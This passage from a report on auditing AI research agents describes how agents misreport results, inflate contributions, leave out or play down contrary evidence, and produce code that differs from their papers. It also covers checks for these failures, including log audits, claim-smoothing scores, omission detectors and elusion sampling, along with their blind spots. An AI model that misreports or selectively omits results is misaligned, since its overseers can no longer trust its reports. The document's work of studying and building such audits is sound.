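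False alarms were also the main difficulty when Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same method in *Beyond the Text* to look for mismatches between papers and code in 96 repositories that AI agents had produced. The method found every repository with a mismatch but classified only 31% of the 96 correctly, which implies that it flagged 94 when only 28 had a mismatch. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Luo and colleagues did not design their auditor for this purpose. Shen and colleagues' own tool, which turns each claim into a structured record and looks for the code that implements it, caught 82% of the faulty repositories and classified 78% of all 96 correctly.

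Shen and colleagues also reran the experiments. They reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code did something different from what the paper described. Reproducing a result is therefore a poor substitute for reading the records. It does not help detect post-hoc selection, because the selected experiment may well give the same number again.

More careful auditing has greatly improved results. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, had one model read the full record of a run segment by segment, keeping a notebook of the task's goals, its constraints and every experimental result. A second model, from a different company, checked each suspected violation against the record and then searched for any the first had missed. The researchers compared the models' findings with those of 17 human experts on 60 runs, which averaged almost 800 steps. The two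 models found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of the models' findings were correct, for an F1 of 0.85. Without the second model's search for missed violations, they would have found only 38.9% of the violations the experts had marked.

Siow and colleagues then audited 300 runs by six combinations of model and agent software, and found at least one violation in 299. Misreported results and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of all findings. These categories include false statements as well as omissions, so the figure doesn't show how often agents leave results out. It does suggest that research agents most often go wrong when they turn the record of a run into a report.

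An audit can also run before the agent delivers its report. In another test, Siow and colleagues kept the agent's session open until an auditor had reviewed the whole run and returned its objections. The average number of remaining violations fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The model that gave the feedback also helped count them, so the true improvement could be smaller.

How well these checks work depends on the system's records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which auditing agents checked 50 claims from each of three research systems against that system's own records. The agents were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which trace where its results came from, than with those of the other two systems. An auditor cannot compare the paper with an experiment missing from the log, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail for misconduct that leaves no trace in the log.

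### Conclusions that are stronger than their sources

With documents, the last step of the procedure is the hardest, because sources seldom contradict a conclusion outright. More often they support part of it, or support it only under certain conditions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. The paper's tool, SmoothScore, automates steps 3 and 4 of the procedure.

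It first extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, keeping every hedge. For each conclusion and each cited document, a "support agent" collects the findings that back the conclusion and a "skeptic agent" collects those that contradict or limit it. The skeptic also labels findings that confirm a limitation the conclusion already admits, so that a careful claim doesn't lose marks for its own caveats. The tool then groups the findings by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence:

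- 1: it can stand as written.
- 2: it needs a caveat.
- 3: its direction is right, but its scope, comparison or confidence has to change.
- 4: it needs substantial narrowing, or a mixed verdict in its place.
- 5: it needs replacing.

Counting the findings for and against each claim would give different results from the scores. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, a method of training reasoning models, would become mainstream. The agents found 61 items in favour and 77 against, yet the claim scored 2. Most of the objections were about where the method works badly, which is compatible with its becoming mainstream. A Gemini report on fake GPS signals scored 4. It said that combining sensors guaranteed an attacker could not mislead a vehicle, but according to the sources, this defence often helps and sometimes fails.

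Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on questions from four sets of research tasks. They counted a score of 3 or more as material smoothing, which affected between 23% and 93% of claims, depending on the system and the task set. Gemini Deep Research was the worst on all four sets, with 22% to 35% of its claims scoring at least 4, compared with 1% to 4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini also cited the most documents, but that doesn't seem to be the cause, because within each system the number of cited documents had little consistent relation to the score.

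The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves, and their scores matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge model matched the first researcher about as well, at 56% and 93%. But when the judge found material smoothing in a claim, that researcher agreed only 62% of the time, so the judge may be too strict. Two other judge models were stricter still, although they ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order.

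SmoothScore's main limitation for an audit of omissions is that it examines only the documents the report cites. In the hospital case, the skeptic agent would notice that one cited trial found a benefit only in patients under 70. It would not see the trial on falls, which the research agent opened but didn't cite. An auditor with a log could run the same two agents over everything the system opened. With six conclusions and ten opened documents, that would take 120 readings, instead of 48 for the four cited trials.

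### Whether the system opened what it cited

A log can also show that the system never read the part of a source that contains the bad news. Singha Roy and colleagues counted how often each system opened the pages it cited. These are the results for the largest of their question sets, ResearcherBench:

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 28% |
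| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | Not visible |

Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. The figures for the two Claude models warrant more caution, because Anthropic's encrypted search results may have given them a good deal of text from pages they had not opened. Gemini's interface returned only the finished report and its links, so an auditor could not check what Gemini had read.

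Opening pages is not enough to prevent smoothing. QUEST, an open research agent, visited most of the pages it cited on these questions but still smoothed more than half of its claims. Another model read each page for it and passed on only extracts relevant to its search, which could easily filter out contrary findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether fuller reading helps by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents, with added instructions, or with both. The instructions were to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources and avoid conclusive language unless the sources justified it. The documents alone reduced the share of materially smoothed claims from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. The instructions alone reduced it to 26% and 44%, and the two together reduced it to 12%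 and 25%.

This remedy takes little effort for sources the system has already found, and the log can show which part of it matters more. If the model saw only a snippet, it should be made to read the page. If it had the full text and ignored half of it, better instructions are more likely to help.

### One-sided answers

Some reports include no opposing evidence, which an auditor can detect without the log. *DeepTRACE* applied its test for one-sidedness to 168 debate questions in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of them. The rate was 63.1% for both Perplexity and You.com, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Another You.com tool, ARI, which listed about 199 sources per answer, gave no one-sided answers.

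Many of the questions were leading. GPT-5 mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when the researchers asked why we should ban it, and mostly against one when they asked why we should not. A user who asks for one side's arguments may want only those, so the rates partly measure how closely the systems followed the question. The products have also changed since 2025. The researchers checked their judge model against people on other tasks, but they report no such check for its sorting of statements into for and against.

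When an answer is one-sided, the auditor can search the log for opposing evidence. The sources that a tool lists but never cites are a good place to start. You.com's deep research mode left 66.3% of its listed sources uncited. If opposing evidence turns up there, the system found it and left it out. If the log contains none, the auditor can't tell from the comparison whether the evidence doesn't exist or the system never looked for it.

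## Asking a second model what is missing

The quickest way to automate a completeness check is to give a second model the sources and the report and ask, "Is anything important missing?" Models do this badly, even though they are fairly good at spotting false or unsupported statements. A reviewer can check a false statement by comparing it with the source, but an omission is harder to find because there is no passage in the report to check. Without being told which facts to try, the reviewer has to pick out a fact in the source, judge that it matters, and search the whole report to confirm that it isn't there.

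### Deletions with both texts in view

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested models on finding missing text in about the easiest setting possible. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of GitHub code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The two texts together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a short program could do the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

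The models found additions much more easily than omissions. When the researchers inserted stray lines into the poems and code instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a single gap in an otherwise good report.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on the most relevant parts of its input as it produces each word. A deleted line leaves nothing in the text for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models gained 17 and 22 points. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker showing where to look would help any reader.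 An auditor also can't place these markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

The 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find plain deletions more easily. But Fu and colleagues warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument. A research report paraphrases its sources, so a reviewer can't find its omissions by matching lines.

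### Answer keys with words added or removed

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared additions and omissions when the reviewer had no intact copy. They used answer keys listing the words that can express a given meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right words from others, and left the rest intact. A model then reviewed each key and proposed words to remove or add.

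| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 57% |

The two smallest models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. GPT-5.1 caught additions only 1.5 times as often, but much of the improvement came from proposing more words of every kind. The 72-billion-parameter model proposed more than five unneeded additions for each intact key, compared with about one for the smaller models. GPT-5.1 proposed additions to 84% of the intact keys.

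WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of these false alarms may have been correct. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on keys with exact answers. The model was given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so it could find an omission by checking each word. It caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions, but it proposed removals from 64% of the intact keys and additions to 54%. After subtracting these false alarms, its detection rate was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the rate for omissions was too low to distinguish from chance.

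The subtraction may be too harsh, because the model scored a hit only if it named the exact word the researchers had planted or removed, whereas any change to an intact key apparently counted as a false alarm. But this applies to both kinds of error, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

More rounds of review don't necessarily uncover what is missing. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a word belongs in the key once someone names it. It will remove every wrong word, but it can restore a missing word only if it thinks of that word. If the reviewers only cut, each round makes the key more accurate but no more complete. Similarly, several critics challenging a research report's claims could make it sounder without recovering any omitted evidence. A rival model rewarded for finding gaps would also have to name the missing evidence.

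One result in the same paper suggests that letting a model reason before it answers may help. When GPT-5.1 had to list every word that satisfied a simple rule, its F1 was 0.67 when it answered at once and 0.98 when it could reason first. Chen and colleagues think reasoning let it test the words one at a time.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Checking medical notes is closer to a real audit. Many clinics use AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test whether other models could find the scribes' omissions.

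The researchers first wanted to use clinicians' notes as the answer key, but all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript of the same consultation. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript and corrected the note until it matched the list. They then made 500 copies with one error each. In 298 they removed a fact from the place where the note mainly recorded it, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

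The researchers tested eight versions of a model judge. The versions differed in whether the judge was told to check only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The researchers measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

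An auditor has no intact copy to compare with the report, so the task is harder than these figures suggest. Judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. Asking about completeness mainly made them more suspicious of every note. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce a usable detector either when the judge had to answer without reasoning first.

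A judge from the Gemini family showed the same asymmetry but did better on single notes. In one version, it caught about a fifth of the notes with omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of the complete ones. Better models may therefore reduce the problem without a change in method.

### Turning absence into itemised checks

What worked better was to replace the open question with many small ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in five steps:

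1. List the facts. A model reads only the transcript and writes down each clinically important fact separately, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. Grade their importance. Another pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then uses a written rubric to grade the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. Ask a closed question about each fact, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?"
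4. Take a second look at every fact that the model marked absent.
5. Flag the note if any critical fact is still absent.

In the hospital's case, the model would read the trial on falls and list the finding that patients on the supplement fell more often and broke more bones. The hospital's materiality rule makes that finding critical. The model would then check whether the report mentions it, which is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

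The rubric makes the grading more consistent. Without one, two models' grades agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). With the rubric, kappa was 0.66, although the two tests used different pairs of models and different facts.

A list of facts helps more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each one. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. With separate verdicts, it reached 0.79. Averaging the verdicts can hide an omission, because one missing allergy barely changes the score. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a held-out set of notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. A cut-off on the average of the same verdicts,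 with the same rate of false alarms, caught 7.6%.

Fox and colleagues found a second version by accident. A program that automatically rewrites prompts had produced one that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one in a single answer. The prompt did poorly when the judge had to answer immediately, but worked when the judge could reason first. The judge scored each note out of 10, and the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

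| | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Critical omissions that it caught | 58.9% | 39.7% |
| Contents of a flag | A score below 10 | The missing fact and its grade |
| Cost per note | $0.046 | $0.45 |

The single prompt is the better screening tool because it catches more and costs about a tenth as much. But someone then has to reread the whole note to find what is wrong, whereas the pipeline identifies the fact to look for. Neither is close to reliable. The pipeline's overall score is also poor at detecting invented content, since a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the note, so an auditor who uses the pipeline still needs a separate check for false statements.

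The test may favour the pipeline, which works much as the researchers did when they built the benchmark. Fox and colleagues answer that another fact-by-fact method, with its own prompts, did about as well at telling the notes in each pair apart. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. That physician was one of the authors, who sell evaluation tools, and no outside clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions. The researchers have released the notes and prompts, so others can repeat the test.

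### Facts restated elsewhere

Both versions almost always fail when a fact removed from one place still appears elsewhere in the note, because they check only whether the note contains the fact. In 57 of the test notes, the researchers removed a fact from its main place but left a full restatement. The pipeline flagged none of the 57, and the single prompt flagged four.

Such a note can still have an omission, because in 55 of the 61 notes of this kind in the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the examination findings, for example, would miss a finding that appears only in the discussion of the diagnosis. Repetition is common in real notes, and about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place.

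Research reports have the same structure. If the hospital's agent mentions the extra falls in a table near the end but not in its summary, a yes-or-no check of the whole report will still pass it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they haven't tested this. The auditor would then ask whether the summary mentions the falls.

### How often a flag is right

Whether a flag deserves attention depends on how common omissions are. If *p* is the share of reports with an omission, *d* the share of those that the check flags, and *f* the share of complete reports that it flags by mistake, then

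*share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

The single prompt has *d* = 0.369 and *f* = 0.062. If 20% of 1,000 reports have an omission, it flags about 74 of the 200 flawed reports and 50 of the 800 complete ones, so about 60% of its flags are correct. If only 5% have an omission, it flags about 18 of the 50 flawed reports and 59 of the 950 complete ones, so about 24% of its flags are correct.

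The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only seven false alarms in 112 complete notes. Across that rate's 95% confidence interval, the 60% figure ranges from 43% to 75%. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a report is complete. If 20% of reports have omissions, about 14% of the unflagged reports would still have one.

A companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gives a base rate for omissions in real notes. It examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of models then rejected every one that it could reasonably dismiss. The panel had two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, and a third model to break ties. Verified omissions remained in 15.4% of the notes. At that rate, about half of the single prompt's flags would be right.

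However, the base rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. On a sample of the proposed errors, the harsher of the two reviewers accepted 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An overseer can't know what share of the flags to expect to be right without first setting a materiality rule.

The benchmark cut-offs also failed when the researchers applied them to 261 of these real notes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those the panel had cleared. The panel was strict, so some of the cleared notes probably lacked facts. With a new cut-off chosen on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with 5.2% false alarms, which is close to its benchmark result. Anyone using such a check therefore needs a set of reports from their own field that people have judged complete,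 so that they can set the cut-off.

### Human reviewers

People miss omissions too, but apparently not more than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The two itemised methods had similar detection rates, although the physicians did a different task and didn't have the source documents. Other published detection rates for human reviewers reach 92% on easier tasks. Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their own notes, so nobody has yet compared people and models directly on this benchmark.

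### From clinical notes to research reports

The same weakness appears outside medicine. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspect than a randomly chosen one without it. Asking a small open model eight times whether something was missing scored 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Checking whether the summary implied the specific fact scored 0.64, so itemising helped slightly here too.

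Karkehabadi and colleagues did better by altering a fact in the source. They might change "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "nearly two thirds", then measure how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and hardly move if it doesn't. Averaging over several such changes gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 across four models. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the scores to about 0.6. The method also requires someone to choose the fact first, which is much of the difficulty for an auditor.

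Itemised checks would probably help with research reports too, but the clinical detection rates are unlikely to apply. A clinical note is supposed to keep most of the important facts from one conversation, whereas a research report leaves out most of what its sources contain, so grading facts by importance matters much more. Even with clinical notes, when Fox and colleagues made the pipeline flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

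Auditing more sources produces more false alarms. If the pipeline had a 2.7% chance of a false alarm on each document, independently of the others, an audit of ten documents would raise at least one about 24% of the time (1 − 0.973¹⁰). An auditor can limit false alarms by listing only the findings that the materiality rule covers, such as the main result and the serious harms of each trial.

A yes-or-no check can also pass a finding that the report mentions but plays down, which is why SmoothScore's skeptic agents compare whole conclusions with the evidence against them. The list of facts is limited to what is in the documents the second model receives. If the auditor supplies only the ten documents that the hospital's agent opened, the large trial at result 11 will not be on the list.

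## Sampling the documents the system passed over

To find out whether an agent missed anything like the large trial at result 11, an auditor has to look at documents the agent never opened. The hospital's archive holds only 412 documents, so one person could read everything the report leaves out. A bigger job might return thousands of documents, most of them irrelevant, in which case the auditor can read a random sample and estimate how many relevant documents remain.

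Lawyers developed most of the method. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, often after searching millions of emails and files. Searchers are poor judges of how well they have done. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search a collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the results looked good to them.

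### The elusion test

The lawyers' check is called an elusion test. Adapted to a research agent, it has five steps:

1. List every document in the evidence pool that the report does not use. If the pool is the returned results, the harness's log supplies the list.
2. Draw a random sample from the list, giving each document the same chance. The auditor should do this after the agent has finished.
3. Have someone who knows the subject and took no part in the search judge whether each sampled document is relevant.
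4. Divide the number of relevant documents by the sample size. The result estimates the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those the system passed over.
5. Multiply that rate by the number of documents passed over to estimate how many relevant ones the system missed, then calculate recall.

If *F* is the number of relevant documents the system used, *N* the number it passed over and *e* the elusion rate, then

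*recall = F / (F + eN)*

Suppose an agent's searches return 10,000 documents, and its report uses 400 and passes over the other 9,600. Assume for now that all 400 are relevant. If a sample of 300 from the 9,600 contains six relevant documents, the elusion rate is about 2%. The agent has missed about 192 relevant documents, and its recall is about 400/592, or 68%.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

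If none of the 300 documents is relevant, the same arithmetic gives a recall of 100%. The true recall may be lower, because a random sample can easily miss a few relevant documents among 9,600. The auditor therefore needs an upper confidence bound on the elusion rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the sample.

If a share *p* of the passed-over documents is relevant, the chance that one random document is irrelevant is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all are is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

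*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, a sample of 300 documents with no relevant ones gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. The exact calculation gives slightly less, which allows for about 95 missed documents among the 9,600. Recall may therefore be as low as 400/495, or 81%, even though every document in the report is relevant and the sample turned up no missed ones. The agent may also have missed nothing. The bound means only that if it had missed more than about 95, fewer than one sample in 20 would have contained no relevant documents.

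Larger samples narrow the range:

| Documents read, none relevant | Relevant documents that could remain | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 280 | 59% |
| 300 | about 95 | 81% |
| 650 | about 43 | 90% |
| 1,400 | about 19 | 95% |
| 2,500 | about 10 | 98% |

Finding one relevant document among the 300 weakens the result considerably, because up to about 150 relevant documents could remain and recall could be as low as 73%.

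The auditor can also start from a target recall and work back to the sample size. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives the example of a search that found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. For recall to be at least 75%, the search can have missed no more than 1,333 relevant documents, or 1.33% of those discarded. If the auditor expects about 0.65% of the discarded documents to be relevant, a sample of 1,078 is large enough to support the 75% target, as long as no more than seven documents in it are relevant.

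### One buried document

Suppose the agent passed over ten relevant documents in the pile of 9,600. A sample of *n* documents misses all ten with a probability of about (1 − *n*/9,600)¹⁰, so the auditor has to read about 2,500 documents, more than a quarter of the pile, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the agent passed over only one relevant document, the chance of finding it equals the share of the pile that the auditor reads. A 95% chance then requires reading 9,120 documents, and a sample of 300 gives a 3% chance.

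Random sampling can therefore detect widespread omission, but it is unlikely to find a single missed document. If the agent had passed over 400 relevant documents, as many as it used, the chance that a sample of 300 would include none of them is less than three in a million. But a sample with no relevant documents is almost no evidence that the agent didn't skip one decisive trial.

How much this matters depends on how much the documents repeat each other. In 2023, the AI policy organisation The Future Society and the engineering association IEEE published guidelines, the *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, which note that the same information often appears in many documents, so the missed documents usually add little once recall is reasonably high. Grossman and Cormack agree that most relevant documents tend to resemble each other, but they warn that a few may be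 unlike the rest and very important. They consider a search deficient if it systematically excludes those few, whatever its recall. In the hospital's case, the trial that recorded falls is one such document.

### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

A low elusion rate does not prove that a search was thorough. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant and a system finds none of it, the elusion rate is only 1%, but recall is zero.

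The rate means little without the number of relevant documents found. In another ACEDS example, a reviewer reads 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and finds five relevant ones, so between 400 and 3,000 probably remain. That range implies a recall of 91% to 99% if the search found 30,000 relevant documents, but 57% to 91% if it found 4,000.

In 2013, a judge in a lawsuit over Biomet's hip implants mistook a low percentage of missed documents for a small number of them. According to The Future Society and IEEE, the judge learned that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents that a keyword search had excluded were relevant, and concluded that further review would find "a comparatively modest number". The excluded pile was so large that these percentages meant 85,800 to 207,480 relevant documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 in the whole collection.

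When relevant documents are rare, even a large sample leaves recall uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. A reviewer reads 1,500 of the rejected documents and finds ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%, because ten relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate.

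### Documents the system opened and rejected

Many legal teams have sampled only the documents that nobody reviewed. Their recall estimates assume that the reviewers were right about everything they did read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the danger with an invented review of five million documents:

| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Nobody reviewed |
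|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the last group would estimate recall at 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The other two samples show that the reviewers wrongly accepted 25,000 documents and wrongly rejected 300,000, so recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

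Real reviews have shown large gaps too. The same ACEDS article cites a 2024 comparison using 169,000 documents from a real case, in which estimates from elusion samples alone exceeded the fuller estimates by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In the instance with the largest gap, the elusion sample alone gave an estimate of 91%, while the fuller estimate was 55%. The author, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, appears to have selected these five instances, so they don't show the typical gap.

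A study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 provides another example. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. They used active learning, in which software learns from the reviewers' decisions and shows them the documents most likely to be relevant. The software calculated recall as 100%, because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing what the team had decided, and recall estimated from that sample was 64%. The discarded documents did not contain the missing relevant ones, because the team had read those and marked them irrelevant.

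A research agent's documents similarly fall into three groups: those the report uses, those the agent opened but didn't use, and those it never opened. A sample of only unopened documents would miss the trial on falls, which the hospital's agent opened and left out. Sampling all 9,600 unused documents together is better, but if the agent opened only a few hundred of them, a sample of 300 would include few that it opened. The auditor should sample the opened documents separately, or read them all if there are few. The auditor should also sample the documents the report uses, to check that they are relevant. If only 320 of the 400 are, the clean sample of 300 implies that recall could be as low as 77%, not 81%.

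Losses at successive stages compound. If an agent's searches return 85% of the relevant documents in an archive, the agent opens 85% of those, and the report uses 85% of the relevant ones it opened, overall recall is 0.85³, or about 61%. An auditor who measures only one stage will overestimate the agent's recall. The auditor also can't measure the loss at the search stage by sampling the returned results.

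### Errors by the reviewer

The estimate depends on who judges the sample, because competent people disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack conclude from several studies that when two equally qualified teams review the same documents, each team picks out at most about 70% of the documents the other marks as relevant. A good search may therefore score no more than about 70% recall when an independent reviewer checks it. Reviewers should disagree less if the overseer has set a precise rule, such as "a randomised trial with at least 100 patients".

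Reviewers' errors can distort the result in either direction. Suppose the reviewer fails to recognise 30% of relevant documents. A clean sample of 300 then provides only as much assurance as a perfect reviewer's clean sample of 210. The upper bound on missed documents rises from about 95 to about 137, and the lowest recall falls from 81% to 74%. Suppose instead that the reviewer recognises every relevant document but marks one irrelevant document in 100 as relevant. Because nearly all the documents in the pile are irrelevant, the sample will contain about three false finds even if the agent missed nothing, and the auditor will scale these up to 96 missed documents that don't exist.

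Reviewers may also expect a document to be irrelevant if they know the system discarded it. The standard remedy is to shuffle used and unused documents together and hide which group each came from. With a research agent, this means removing search ranks and the agent's stated reasons. Reviewers also shouldn't have read the report, because its citations would show which documents the agent used.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass after this blind one. The reviewer sees where their judgement differs from the original decision and may revise their judgement, and a log records every change. This can correct careless mistakes, but the reviewer may also defer to the system under audit. An auditor who uses a second pass should report the estimate before and after the changes.

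Having three people judge each document and decide by majority vote can reduce the errors further, though Grossman and Cormack note that this rarely happens. They also suggest having two equally qualified teams judge the sample separately. The auditor uses one team's judgements as the standard and checks whether the system does at least as well by that standard as the other team. They consider this more convincing than a recall figure alone because it allows for ordinary disagreement between reviewers, but in 2020 they knew of nobody who had tried it.

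### Getting more from the same reading time

The simplest design is one random sample from the whole collection, including both used and unused documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend it for most legal reviews. In their example, a quarter of the documents are relevant, so a sample of 1,600 contains about 400 relevant documents and measures recall to within about three percentage points. But if only about 4% of the 10,000 documents in the agent's pool are relevant, a sample of 1,600 would contain only about 64, and the margin of error at 80% recall would be about ten percentage points.

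Stratified sampling is more efficient here. The auditor divides the documents into groups, samples each group separately, scales up the number of relevant documents found in each sample to the size of its group, and adds the results. Besides separating used, opened and unopened documents, the auditor might group them by search query, language or the agent's reason for rejecting them. This is worth the extra work if the agent is likely to make different mistakes in different groups. For example, it might judge trials reported in English well but dismiss most of those reported in Japanese.

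Relevant documents are often most common just below the point where the agent stopped reading, so the auditor can also sample more heavily there. Suppose the auditor reads 200 of the 600 documents nearest this cutoff and 100 of the other 9,000. This will probably find more missed documents, but if the 100 are all irrelevant, up to about 265 relevant documents could remain among the 9,000. If the auditor instead sampled 300 from the whole pile and found none relevant, at most about 95 could remain. Sampling near the cutoff also works badly if the agent consistently ranks some kind of relevant document very low. Ahmadia and colleagues warn of this risk with active learning, and suggest sampling across the full range of scores to look for these blind spots.

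The best way to avoid missing a single important document is to choose documents by how much they could change the conclusion. The hospital's materiality rule covers randomised trials with at least 100 patients and trials that found serious harm. If titles and abstracts identify 500 such documents among the 9,600, the auditor can read all 500 and will see any decisive trial among them. A random sample of 500 would include any particular trial only 5% of the time. If there are too many to read, the auditor can sample this group more heavily than the rest, as long as they adjust the estimate for the different sampling rates.

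Grossman and Cormack also recommend searching the discarded documents for as many different kinds of relevant material as possible, which they compare to audit sampling in accounting. At the hospital, the auditor might search for "falls", "fracture" or "no benefit". This works only if the auditor can guess what a missing document would look like. Documents found this way can't be used in the recall estimate because they don't come from a random sample, but even one can show that the agent left out something material.

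### What courts and protocols require

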